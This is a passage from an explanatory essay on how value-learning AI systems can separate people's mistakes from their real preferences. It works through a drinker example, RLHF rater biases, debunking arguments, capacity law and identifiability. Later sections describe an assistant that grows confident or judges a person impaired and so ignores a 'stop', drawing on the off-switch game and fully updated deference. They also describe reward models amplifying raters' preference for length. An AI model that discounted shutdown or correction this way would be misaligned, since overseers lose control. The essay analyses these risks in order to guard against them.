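| Tired, ten bottles | £21.25 | £18.75 |

The person stops at the best point every time, but every answer is still biased towards the starting number. A learner could use the model's prediction that anchoring should grow when thinking takes more effort and shrink when the stakes are high. Kurzban's account of fatigue implies much the same for errors in general. The assistant can reduce the bias by asking once from a low starting number and once from a high one. The two errors cancel exactly here because of the numbers chosen, but they would partly cancel in most cases.

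The real calculation is harder than this, because people don't know in advance how much another round of thought will help. The approach also shares a weakness with error management. Almost any error can look like the best use of limited effort if a theorist can choose afterwards how heavily to weigh effort against accuracy. The approach properly explains a bias only when someone measures that weight separately, or shows that the bias rises and falls with it.

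Unlike the evolutionary theories, resource rationality doesn't depend on what life was like in the Stone Age. It would apply equally to a recently evolved mind, because an intelligence with little capacity for abstract thought has to ration it, which leads to shortcuts. The theory therefore doesn't fit Dearnaley's division between old shortcuts and recent flaws.

### Comparing outcomes and choosing over time

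Anchoring and base-rate neglect distort numerical estimates that people want to get right. Other biases affect how people compare outcomes even when they have all the facts, so the assistant can't correct them just by supplying better information.

Framing is when the wording of a choice changes what someone chooses. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 of 100 people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that 10 of 100 die. Suppose the operation is better for the patient by 0.5 units and β is 1. If the first wording adds a push of 1 towards the operation and the second a push of 1 away from it, the patient accepts 82 percent of the time with the first and 38 percent with the second. Neither wording is neutral, so the assistant can't find the true answer by choosing the fairer one. But it can use both on separate occasions, and the pushes cancel if they are equally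 strong. If the patient gives the same answer both times, the wording probably didn't decide it.

Biologists have an explanation for why animals gamble when they face a loss. Suppose a forager needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One patch reliably supplies 8 units, and another supplies 14 or nothing with equal chance. The gamble gives less food on average, but the safe choice means certain death. This accounts for risks that people take when they really are short of something. In a framing experiment, only the wording differs, so nobody faces a greater shortage. To cover framing effects, the explanation must also assume that talk of losses triggers the response to real shortage, and that assumption needs a separate test.

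Scope neglect is a failure to respond to quantity, as when someone offers the same donation to protect 2,000 birds as to protect 200,000. These offers show that the person cares about birds, but give almost no information about how much more they care about protecting a larger number. A learner should in effect use a normal β for the type of outcome and a β close to zero for the amount.

Dearnaley describes humans as a primate that evolved to live in tribes of around 50 to 100, which suggests that people handle large numbers poorly because their ancestors never had to choose between 2,000 and 200,000 of anything. If this is right, people should respond well to differences between 5 and 50 and stop responding somewhere above a hundred. A rival explanation is that people picture one suffering bird and react to the picture, in which case they should ignore the number even when it is small. The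 two explanations predict different responses to small numbers, so an experiment could distinguish them. A third possibility is that people value each additional bird less, which would be a preference rather than an error.

The drinker's problem is present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is available now. The usual explanation is that our ancestors did better by taking what was there, because food spoils and people break promises.

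A fixed daily chance that a promised reward will vanish doesn't explain why a forager's preferences would reverse, because a delay of one day then lowers the reward's value by the same fraction whether it starts today or in a month. A reversal requires something else, such as doubt about how risky the world is. Suppose the forager thinks it equally likely that promises are completely safe and that half of those remaining fail each day. A promise then has a 75 percent chance of lasting until tomorrow, so the forager should take 10 apples now over 12 tomorrow. But a promise that has lasted 10 days is almost certainly safe, so they should prefer 12 apples on day 11 to 10 apples on day 10.

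That looks like present bias until day 10 arrives. By then the forager has seen the promise hold for 10 days and knows it is safe, so they wait for the 12 apples as planned. The drinker has also had a month of evidence that mornings reliably come, but orders the bottle anyway. Sensible caution about the future can't explain that, though a crude rule that doesn't change with experience, such as "take what is in front of you", could. The assistant would then have some reason to treat the midnight order as a shortcut used outside the conditions it suits.

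Haselton and Nettle list several biases that researchers predicted from error management before looking for them. Framing, scope neglect and present bias are not on the list. For these three, a designer has better reason to rely on the measured pattern of errors than on any explanation of its origin.

### How reward functions inherit raters' shortcuts

The people who rate chatbots' answers for RLHF use shortcuts too. Developers worry in particular about raters who favour answers that are long, sound confident or agree with their own views. Resource rationality can explain this. Checking a claim about tax law might take a rater ten minutes, but they can see in a second that one answer is longer and sounds more confident. A rater who faces no penalty for careless ratings has little reason to spend ten minutes checking.

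Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward function fitted to their choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though it is no better. A padded answer then gets the same score as a concise one that is actually better by 0.41.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idealised case, with the penalty for departing from the original model again set at λ = 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 58.

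Training can also make the shortcut fail. Suppose that in ordinary human writing, the longer of two answers is better 70 percent of the time, because people who know more have more to say. A rater who always picks the longer answer is then right 70 percent of the time with almost no effort. But a model rewarded for length learns to write longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. If length eventually stops tracking quality, the same rater is right only half the time, and their choices give no information about which answer is better. Dearnaley's first explanation attributes biases to an environment that changed over thousands of years. Here the change could take a few rounds of training, and the learner itself would have caused it.

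The preference for agreement may also have a social origin. Haselton and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who writes that people are "embraced or condemned according to their beliefs", so a false belief can be useful if it wins allies. Haselton and Nettle report that people hold unrealistically positive views of themselves, and that this bias disappears when they judge someone else. If the same holds for raters, they should overrate a flattering answer about their own essay but not one about a stranger's. Developers could check this by having one group write the questions and another rate the answers. If the bias disappears, using separate groups would also be an easy way to avoid it.

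### Whether anyone can test these explanations

People can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any behaviour. They could say that fear helped our ancestors avoid snakes, or that recklessness helped them win mates. Dearnaley accepts in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that such hypotheses are "easier to propose than to test", but says they are still testable.

Error management is open to this objection because it can explain both caution and optimism. Haselton and Nettle discuss an apparent counterexample. People underestimate their chances of falling ill, though the theory seems to predict the opposite, since overlooking an illness can be very harmful. They reply that people are being optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy, and that trying in vain does less harm than not trying when it would have helped. A critic could fairly say that they adjusted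 the theory to fit the result.

But the adjusted theory also predicts that people will be too optimistic about what they control and too fearful about what they don't. Haselton and Nettle point to a study in which people thought they were less likely than average to have a car accident as the driver, but not as a passenger. They also cite an analysis of more than 70 surveys from nine countries, in which people tended to think that their own lives were getting better and that life in their country was getting worse.

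Predictions are better evidence than explanations made afterwards. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. They found this bias in the laboratory, and found no such bias in men judging women. Other researchers predicted that people would underestimate how much a partner had forgiven them, since an unnecessary apology does little harm, and found this too.

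The theory also predicts that a bias strengthens when the more serious error becomes more likely. In one experiment, people who had watched a frightening film saw more anger in photographs of neutral male faces, especially faces from another ethnic group. Men who had watched a romantic film saw more sexual arousal in attractive women's faces, but women showed no such change. In another experiment, students who had read about a local hepatitis outbreak associated disability with disease more strongly than other students. If these results are right, a single b for each person isn't enough, because a frightening news story could change it within minutes.

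Most of this evidence predates the large replications that found little evidence of ego depletion, so a designer should want to see the main results repeated. The comparisons between men and women have another problem, because researchers usually measured how much men overestimated a woman's interest by comparing their estimates with her own report, and she may have had reasons to understate her interest. The theory helps to interpret the gap between the estimates and the report but can't show which is wrong.

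Even a well-tested theory of this type predicts only the direction of b and some of the conditions that change it. A learner also needs the size of b, which has to come from experiments on living people. In their examples of snakes and deserting fathers, Haselton and Nettle chose values for the harm from each error to illustrate the model, and nobody can measure the actual harm in the ancestral environment.

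### When an evolved origin discredits a value

Error management may explain why frightened people see anger in the faces of strangers from another group. Few people would want an assistant to respect that judgement, partly, it seems, because of its origin. They trust it less once they know that it arose because suspicion did little harm even when the stranger was not angry. But natural selection also shaped parents' love for their children, and people could distrust that love for the same reason.

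*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments of this form. It begins with a thought experiment in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they once took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped a value and that selection doesn't track what is really good, and the conclusion is that the value is unjustified.

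Some philosophers use the argument against particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it against egoism, and think it does not undermine concern for everyone's good. François Jaquet uses it against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others, including Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, use it against moral values in general. If the general version worked against every value, a value learner would have no values left to learn.

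One reply is that values don't have to match anything independent of people. The history of table manners doesn't show that the rules of etiquette are mistaken, because those rules depend on what people accept. If morality is similar, its evolved origin doesn't show that it is mistaken either. Dale and Saad doubt that this reply fully answers the challenge. On one version of the view, what is right depends on what people would accept after reflecting with full information. That information includes facts about evolution, which might lead people to reject some of their values.

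Dearnaley draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Under his evolutionary definition of human values, something is a value because it evolved. He avoids the philosophers' argument by making only factual claims about what people's moral intuitions are. But his definition doesn't separate values from biases either, since the fear of strangers evolved too. He encounters this difficulty when he discusses the appetite for rich food. He thinks it's unclear whether people would want an AI system to follow the appetite they have or one better suited to their health, and he observes that people differ on this.

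Dale and Saad also see a practical danger in teaching an AI system to act on debunking arguments. A system trained to discount prejudice against outsiders because it comes from tribal instincts might also discount the importance of friends and family, which arguably comes from the same instincts. Training the system to ignore all such arguments is no safer, because a capable system could encounter them later, or work them out itself, and change its values after its developers have stopped checking. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does. A debunking argument could then reduce a value's influence without removing it all at once.

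Knowing the origin of a judgement therefore helps an assistant more with facts than with values. If someone fears that a stranger is about to attack, the evolutionary origin of that fear gives the assistant a reason to check what the stranger is doing. If a mother would rather spend her savings on her own child than on five children she has never met, there is no comparable fact to check. The assistant can tell her how natural selection shaped parental love and ask whether that changes her mind. If it doesn't, the origin of her preference gives the assistant no further reason to override it.

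## Which state of a person should count

An assistant can call the drinker's midnight order a mistake only by comparing it with a standard it takes to be right. The arithmetic so far treated the noon statement as the better guide, but someone who sided with the midnight self could reverse it and call the noon statement the mistake, on the grounds that the person had forgotten how good wine is. More reports would not show which statement is right, so a designer has to choose a standard. The main candidates are what the person wants when rested and informed, what they endorse in hindsight, what an idealised version of them would want, and what their choices consistently favour, excluding those made in bad conditions.

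### The rested and informed self

People already treat their rested, sober judgment as the standard. They sleep on big decisions, and some hand over their car keys before the first drink. A rested, sober person usually judges better because they can remember both the evening's pleasure and the morning's headache, while a drunk person mostly notices the drink in front of them. This standard also lets the assistant disagree with the drinker without relying on anyone else's values, since it appeals only to what the same person would want when thinking more clearly.

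In its crude form, the standard fails when someone is ill. A healthy person wants to go out to dinner, so an assistant that deferred to the healthy self would send someone with influenza out to dinner. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton suggested a better standard: what a well-informed version of the person would want for themselves if they were about to be in the actual person's position. A healthy person who learns that they will have a fever tonight would also choose to stay in bed.

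This version requires the rested person to predict what it is like to be ill, drunk or in pain, which people do badly. The economist George Loewenstein named this problem the hot–cold empathy gap. People who are calm underestimate how strongly hunger, pain, anger or craving will move them, and people who are craving or angry underestimate how differently they will feel once it passes. In a 2008 experiment by Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, smokers predicted how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette at a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction gave a smaller amount than they wanted once the craving came.

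The drinker at noon probably has the same blind spot. Their goal of stopping may be sound even if they are wrong to predict that they will easily resist a drink. The assistant should trust the goal more than the prediction, and could offer to keep wine off the shopping list.

Childbirth is a harder case for trusting people's calm preferences. In a small 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia a month before labour, during it, and a month afterwards. They tended to want to avoid it before labour, shifted towards wanting it in active labour, and shifted back a month later. The women were calm for two of the three answers, but they knew how bad the pain was only during labour, so an anaesthetist who withheld relief because of the calm answers would be cruel.

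The drinker's case differs because someone who craves a drink at midnight overlooks how it will affect them the next day. A woman in labour overlooks less, and her pain is itself the harm that the anaesthetic removes. People are therefore better judges, when rested, of the consequences they overlook in a heated state, but worse judges of how that state feels.

### What people endorse in hindsight

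Hindsight, which Dearnaley includes in his definition of full alignment, seems to fix this weakness because the person has lived through the outcome and no longer has to imagine it, but by then the person is calm and their memory is fading. The women in the 1984 study were also looking back, and their preferences reverted within a month.

Using healthy people's judgment as the standard can fail in cases of chronic illness. In 2005, Jason Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to dialysis patients and healthy people, and prompted them to record their mood at intervals over a week. The two groups reported about equally good moods, but healthy people who imagined life on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients actually felt. A system that used healthy people as its standard would treat the patients' reports as self-deception, although the evidence suggests that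 the healthy people were wrong about dialysis.

People who have lived with a condition can still disagree about how bad it is. Dylan Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2006 that people whose colostomy had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than people who still had one. Former patients may have forgotten how well they adapted, or current patients may be making the best of a bad situation. An assistant advising someone about the operation should report both views and say which group holds each.

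People can also approve of a bad decision in hindsight because they were lucky. Someone who drove home drunk on an empty road may still think the next day that it was a fine idea.

A more serious difficulty is that an action can change a person so that they later approve of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A person who has adapted to dialysis and a person who has adapted to a controlling partner may both say that they are content. An assistant that aimed for tomorrow's approval could keep giving the drinker alcohol until they no longer wanted to stop and were grateful for it. To rule this out, the assistant would have to know which changes of mind are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that there is no obvious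 way to tell.

### Extrapolated volition

Someone who grew up believing that their illness is a punishment may refuse treatment when rested and never regret it. Neither of the previous standards would count this refusal as a mistake, but coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, might. Under this standard, an AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would then act on the wishes on which the predictions converge.

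The clause about the people we wish we were gives weight to what people want to want. If a drinker wishes to be someone who can resist alcohol, that wish helps decide which of their states should count.

Dearnaley objects in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that the procedure is too loosely defined to depend on, because nobody knows whether it would settle on an answer, or on only one. He adds that Yudkowsky reportedly considered it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Dearnaley meant his evolutionary definition of values to replace it, but he returns to "something rather CEV-like" for evolved preferences that now do harm, such as the appetite for sugar and fat. He says the AI system should discuss with people the answer they would give if they knew more, thought faster and had evolved further, though it should perhaps extrapolate only a certain distance.

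*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a system can improve without knowing the final answer, as long as it can tell which of two nearby options is closer to the ideal. If the direction of improvement becomes ambiguous, the system can't improve further until someone resolves the ambiguity.

Both limits seem wise, because people can check short extrapolations. An assistant can predict what the drinker will say after a night's sleep and find out the next day whether it was right. It can't check a prediction about what the drinker would say after a century of reflection, and any error in its model of the person would grow as the extrapolation got longer. The word "discuss" matters too, because it makes the extrapolation a suggestion that the actual person can reject.

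Dearnaley thinks societies already do something similar. They let people do what they like when little is at stake, then move on to warning labels, nagging and social pressure as the harm grows. He says most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. That is plausible for warning labels, but people who are nagged might not agree that they want it.

### Rankings that no trusted choice contradicts

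Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer economists a standard that needs no ideal self. They separate the options in a choice from its "ancillary conditions", features that may affect what a person picks but that an outside planner would treat as irrelevant, such as the time of the decision or the wording of the question. They treat hunger as a state that changes what food is worth to the person, not as an ancillary condition. An ill person's wish for bed should be treated the same way.

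Their rule ranks option x above option y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that such rankings can't run in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. If someone offered all three, the person could not pick any of them, because each ranks below another. But people do pick something, so the circle is impossible.

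The rule never overrules a choice, so it leaves many questions open when choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude "suspect" choices if evidence other than the choices themselves shows that the person misunderstood the options. For instance, the person's attention may have narrowed, or they may have mispredicted the consequences. Suppose someone picks one thing when they hear the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If they had to read it in a dark room, the choice they made after hearing the options should count.

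The table shows the rule applied to invented choices by the drinker, on the assumption that adding other options to the menu would not change the answers.

| Options | Noon, rested | Six o'clock, sober | Midnight, drunk | Ranked higher if all three count | Ranked higher without midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing or one glass | Nothing | One glass | One glass | Neither | Neither |
| One glass or a bottle | One glass | One glass | Bottle | Neither | One glass |
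| Nothing or a bottle | Nothing | Nothing | Bottle | Neither | Nothing |
| A bottle, or the same bottle at twice the price | Cheaper | Cheaper | Cheaper | Cheaper | Cheaper |

If every choice counts, the assistant learns only that the drinker dislikes overpaying. If the assistant excludes the midnight choice, ordering nothing and ordering one glass both rank above ordering the bottle. The midnight order then meets Bernheim and Rangel's definition of a mistake, a suspect choice that non-suspect choices contradict. The drinker's choices at noon and six o'clock still conflict over one glass, so the rule gives the assistant no grounds for interfering with that choice.

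Whether the midnight choice should be excluded depends on why. Bernheim and Rangel rely on their earlier work on addiction, which argues that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards. On their account, the forecasts go wrong near cues that the person associates with the drug, so choices made away from those cues, such as a commitment in advance, are better guides. This reasoning applies to an addicted drinker who can see the bottle, but not to someone who simply enjoys wine more in the evening than at noon.

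They refuse to favour calm choices in general. Some people think distance from a reward protects a decision from temptation, while others think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is close. A record of choices can't show which view is right. Asking the drinker which self to trust doesn't settle it either, because the assistant has to ask at some particular time, and an answer given at noon only adds another opinion held at noon.

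The rule also needs an adjustment for noise, because a single wrong answer is enough to undo a ranking. With the earlier figures, a rested person answers wrongly 12 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is 72 percent, and the assistant would soon be unable to rank anything. The assistant should first estimate the person's usual answer in each condition and then apply the rule to those estimates.

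### What people admit only when drunk

Ignoring everything a drunk person says would discard some true information. Suppose the drinker tells the assistant at midnight that they hate their job, and denies it the next morning. At midnight they may not be thinking about the embarrassment that would normally keep them quiet, so being drunk may make them more candid about work even though it worsens their judgement about wine.

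An example with invented numbers shows how the formula can represent this. At first, the drinker is assumed equally likely to hate the job or not. Sober, they have β = 2, but shame adds a push of 3 towards denial. They would then deny hating the job 73 percent of the time if they did hate it and 99 percent of the time if they didn't, so a sober denial multiplies the odds that they hate it by 0.74. Drunk, they have β = 0.5 and no shame, so an admission multiplies the odds by 1.65. Together, the two reports leave the odds at 1.2 to 1 that they hate the job, as they said when drunk. A sober admission would have multiplied the odds by 40.

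At 1.2 to 1 the assistant knows almost nothing, so it shouldn't send the resignation letter the drinker dictated at midnight. It could ask about work on a quiet afternoon, in a way that makes it easy to say yes. But the drinker may have good reasons to keep the matter private. Wanting to hide a feeling is not a mistake, and if the assistant kept raising the subject, it would be treating that wish as one.

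### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Searching for a person's real preference assumes that there is one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" for the attempt to work out what people would choose if nothing impaired their reasoning, and they count Bernheim and Rangel's exclusion of suspect choices as a version of it. They argue that purification presupposes an inner agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that distorts them, and that economists have never explained how this agent reasons.

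They illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is prominently displayed. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. It is hard to see why the position of the cake would stop affecting him. Joe took the cake because he saw it and fancied it, and he made no error of reasoning that greater intelligence could correct.

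If SuperReasoner is as changeable as Joe, U(cake) − U(fruit) has no fixed value for either of them, so a learner can't find one by adjusting its β and b.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that purification doesn't require an inner agent. A woman may care about her health, know that sugar binges harm it, and regret every binge. Her own concerns, beliefs and regrets show that she would skip the binge if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer him in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) and acknowledge that he doesn't fully share the view they attack.

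Hausman's reply works for his example. The drinker is more like the woman than like Joe, because the drinker has a plan, has a reason for it and has regretted past exceptions to it, while nothing else in Joe's mind conflicts with choosing the cake. A learner could accept both points by allowing U to be indeterminate for some comparisons and calling a choice a mistake only when the person's other attitudes count against it.

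In another defence of their framework, Bernheim and Rangel say that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying preference. Thoma (2021) argues that economists who accept a view of this kind can defend the framework against Sugden's criticism. Sugden, by contrast, does not start by measuring welfare. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he defends the claim that opportunity comes before welfare.

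Sugden would judge an assistant by the options it leaves people, which seems to favour delivering the wine. But at noon the drinker also wanted the option of binding themselves for the evening, and the assistant can't give them both options.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target at all. If someone's preferences change because they learned something, the newer ones are better informed. If they drift, or change because the person deliberately took up a new way of life, neither set is better informed. Combining them would require deciding how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves, which is hard.

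They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it is cautious about applying a preference from one context in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the decision to them. It also recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests.

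This proposal makes raters' mistakes easier to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. A tired rater who approves a false statement about tax law has therefore made a mistake in the ordinary sense, and we can say so without a theory of the rater's true self. The drinker's case is still hard, because an assistant needs a mistake model to judge whether the midnight order expresses the person's values or conflicts with them.

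### When no unimpaired self is available

Unlike a drunk person, someone with advanced dementia will not think more clearly in the morning. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a person's choices can't guide anyone when nearly all of them are suspect. They suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound, meaning people who make the same non-suspect choices or respond to experiences with the same feelings. They add that for someone who has paralysing anxiety attacks, a calm person's choices would be the wrong substitute, because a calm person doesn't have to live through the attacks. The analyst should instead predict what a clear-thinking person would choose if they had the attacks.

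A person may have left instructions before becoming ill. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin thought doctors should respect it, because the competent Margo was entitled to decide what her whole life should be like. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors owe their care to the woman in front of them, and that healthy people can't foresee what such a life will be worth to them.

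The dialysis findings support Dresser if Margo refused treatment in the document because she expected to be miserable. She isn't, so that reason no longer holds. But if she refused because she didn't want her life to end in dependence, her present good mood doesn't show that she was wrong. An assistant that helps someone write such a document should ask for their reasons as well as their instructions.

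### How the law judges capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how courts and doctors decide when to set aside what someone says. They must start by presuming that an adult can decide for themselves, and they assess whether the person can make a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. An unwise decision is not enough to show this, and others must take practical steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't.

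A diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone can make a decision either. In 1993, before the Act, an English court upheld the right of a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, to refuse an amputation for a gangrenous foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had been a great doctor, but the judge found that he understood and could weigh what his doctors had told him.

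The legal test resembles a mistake model with separate values of β and b for each question. Someone too drunk to sell a house may still be able to refuse a lift home. But a person who passes the legal test gets the final say, even if everyone else is confident that they are wrong. A learner that treats every statement as evidence doesn't give anyone that authority, so a designer who thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes has to add that right separately.

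Adults can also make an advance decision to refuse a treatment in case they later lose capacity, but they can't use one to demand a treatment. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. An advance decision stops being valid if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it.

The drinker could make a private version by telling the assistant at noon to refuse wine orders after ten at night. Because of the empathy gap, the arrangement should have an expiry date and an exception for withdrawal symptoms. The drinker should also be able to cancel it whenever they are sober, so that the assistant doesn't enforce a plan they have given up.

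### Overruling people by calling them impaired

Letting a system set aside the instructions of impaired people in effect gives it an incentive to find impairment, and almost everyone is tired, upset or biased about something. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that few doctors elsewhere recognised, which let officials dismiss the dissidents' opinions without answering them.

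A learner could reach a similar result through correct arithmetic. In the earlier example, the assistant gave a 30 percent chance that the sender of a message was drunk. When the sender asked for the bottle, the assistant raised this to 38 percent, having no view on whether stopping was better. If it had already been 99 percent sure that stopping was better, the same request would have raised the chance to 68 percent. The surer the assistant is that stopping is better, the more it attributes disagreement to drunkenness, and the less the disagreement can change its mind.

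The legal rule about unwise decisions guards against this. An assistant could follow it by requiring evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on what the person wants, such as slurred speech or a bar bill. It would lose some information, because drunk people do ask for wine more often. That loss seems acceptable because it keeps the assistant's opinions out of its diagnosis.

### Why a drunk "stop" differs from a drunk "go ahead"

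Suppose the drinker has asked the assistant to sell an old piano, and a buyer is waiting. A wrong sale does 20 units of harm, because the piano is gone, while a needless delay does 1. The assistant should therefore sell only if the odds that selling is right are better than 20 to 1.

If drinking makes the person less reliable about the piano but doesn't bias them, with β at 0.5, then either answer shifts the odds by a factor of 1.65.

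- If the assistant is 97 percent sure that selling is right, the odds are 32 to 1 and it is about to sell. A drunk "stop" lowers them to 19.6 to 1, so it should wait.
- If it is only 90 percent sure, the odds are 9 to 1 and it is holding off. A drunk "go ahead" raises them to about 15 to 1, so it should still wait. A rested "go ahead" would raise them to 66 to 1, and it should sell.

"Stop" and "go ahead" are equally good evidence of what a drunk person wants, but the assistant obeys only "stop" because a mistaken sale does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken delay.

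The same calculation applies to "stop" as to any other instruction. If the drinker has hit their head and tells the assistant to cancel the ambulance, cancelling is the step that may be impossible to undo, so the assistant should require the high odds before it cancels.

Worryingly, the same calculation would let the assistant ignore a drunk "stop" if it were 99 percent sure about selling the piano. The odds would still be 60 to 1 in favour, so it would sell. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed a similar situation in 2017, which they called the "off-switch game". A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let them switch it off, because it can learn from their decision. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain or rates the person as less rational. A mistake model can increase the machine's certainty and lower its estimate of the person's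 rationality, and one that sets β to zero for drunk people removes the reason altogether.

Alignment researchers call the end of this process fully updated deference. Once a learner thinks it has learned everything a person's corrections could teach it, it has no further reason to follow them. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley imagines an AI reasoning that it should "absolutely comply" if humans try to shut it down in an emergency, because it may have flaws it can't detect. He then notes that fully updated deference may limit this compliance.

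Some doubt about the model helps. Suppose the assistant allows a 5 percent chance that its model of the drinker is worthless, in which case selling is as likely to be wrong as right. Its confidence falls from 99 to about 96.6 percent, and the drunk "stop" now leaves odds of 17 to 1 in favor of selling, so it waits. But a learner could drop that doubt after a long run of successful predictions, even if some of them never tested the part of the model that is wrong.

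For emergency shutdown, a designer can avoid the problem by treating "stop" as a command and not applying β to it. A drunk or malicious person could then halt useful work, but this does little harm if the system can stop safely and resume later. If stopping is dangerous, as when the system is running a ventilator, the designer has to specify in advance how to hand over control safely.

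## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from values

Suppose a person decides to stop drinking for the night 73 percent of the time when rested and 27 percent of the time when drunk. Two explanations fit this behaviour. The natural one is that stopping is better for them and alcohol makes them more likely to choose another bottle. It could also be that another bottle is better for them, and they stop more often when sober because sober people worry more about what others think.

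The following example uses invented numbers to put both explanations into the formula P(A) = σ(βΔ − b). As before, A is stopping, Δ is how much better stopping is for the person, and b is a push towards the bottle, or towards stopping if b is negative. β is 1 throughout.

| Explanation | Chance of stopping when rested | Chance of stopping when drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is better (Δ = +1), and alcohol adds a push of 2 towards the bottle | σ(1 − 0) = 73% | σ(1 − 2) = 27% |
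| The bottle is better (Δ = −1), and sobriety adds a push of 2 towards stopping | σ(−1 + 2) = 73% | σ(−1 − 0) = 27% |

Both rows give the same probabilities, σ(1) and σ(−1), so any record of choices is as likely under one explanation as under the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. An assistant that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the alcohol explanation will still have those odds after a million choices.

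The choices show that alcohol shifts this person's answers by 2 in log-odds, but not which condition gives the undistorted answer. Any value of Δ fits, as long as b is Δ − 1 when the person is rested and Δ + 1 when they are drunk. At Δ = 0, for instance, the person gains nothing either way, and the two conditions push their answers by 1 in opposite directions.

More data of the same kind don't separate Δ from b. If the assistant also watches the person when they are ill, it gains one more percentage to fit and one more unknown push. If it offers them money to stop, the formula becomes σ(β(Δ + m) − b), where m is the value of the payment. The assistant can then work out β from how their answers change with m, but Δ and b still appear only in the combination βΔ − b. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of this data could single out one explanation.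 The earlier calculations about drunk reports avoided the problem by taking b as known.

Some ambiguity remains even when people never make mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only the behaviour can distinguish them, because the limit comes from the model itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the same problem through decades of economics, where researchers try to infer people's preferences and beliefs together. They do better when they already know the goal. A tennis player presumably serves to win the game, so an odd choice of serve reveals something about the player's beliefs, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what the drinker wants.

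### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of the problem. They treat a person's behaviour as the output of a "planner" applied to a reward function. The planner is whatever turns what the person wants into what they do, including all their biases. A complete mistake model would effectively describe the planner.

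"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, as in Christiano's lookup table, so the difficulty can't be a shortage of data. The paper shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The drinker's choices are therefore compatible with a love of wine, a hatred of wine, or a desire unrelated to wine, such as collecting stamps.

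This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning. A learner doesn't need the scale of a reward function, and it can resolve other ambiguities by observing a rational person in enough different environments. But if the person may be irrational in unknown ways, the learner could observe them in every possible environment and still be unable to infer what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much a learner could lose. Whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose a wrong decision about the bottle loses 1 unit either way, and the assistant orders it with probability q. Its expected loss is q if stopping is better and 1 − q if the bottle is better. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least a half. Tossing a coin keeps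 the larger of the two as small as possible, but the expected loss is still half a unit.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

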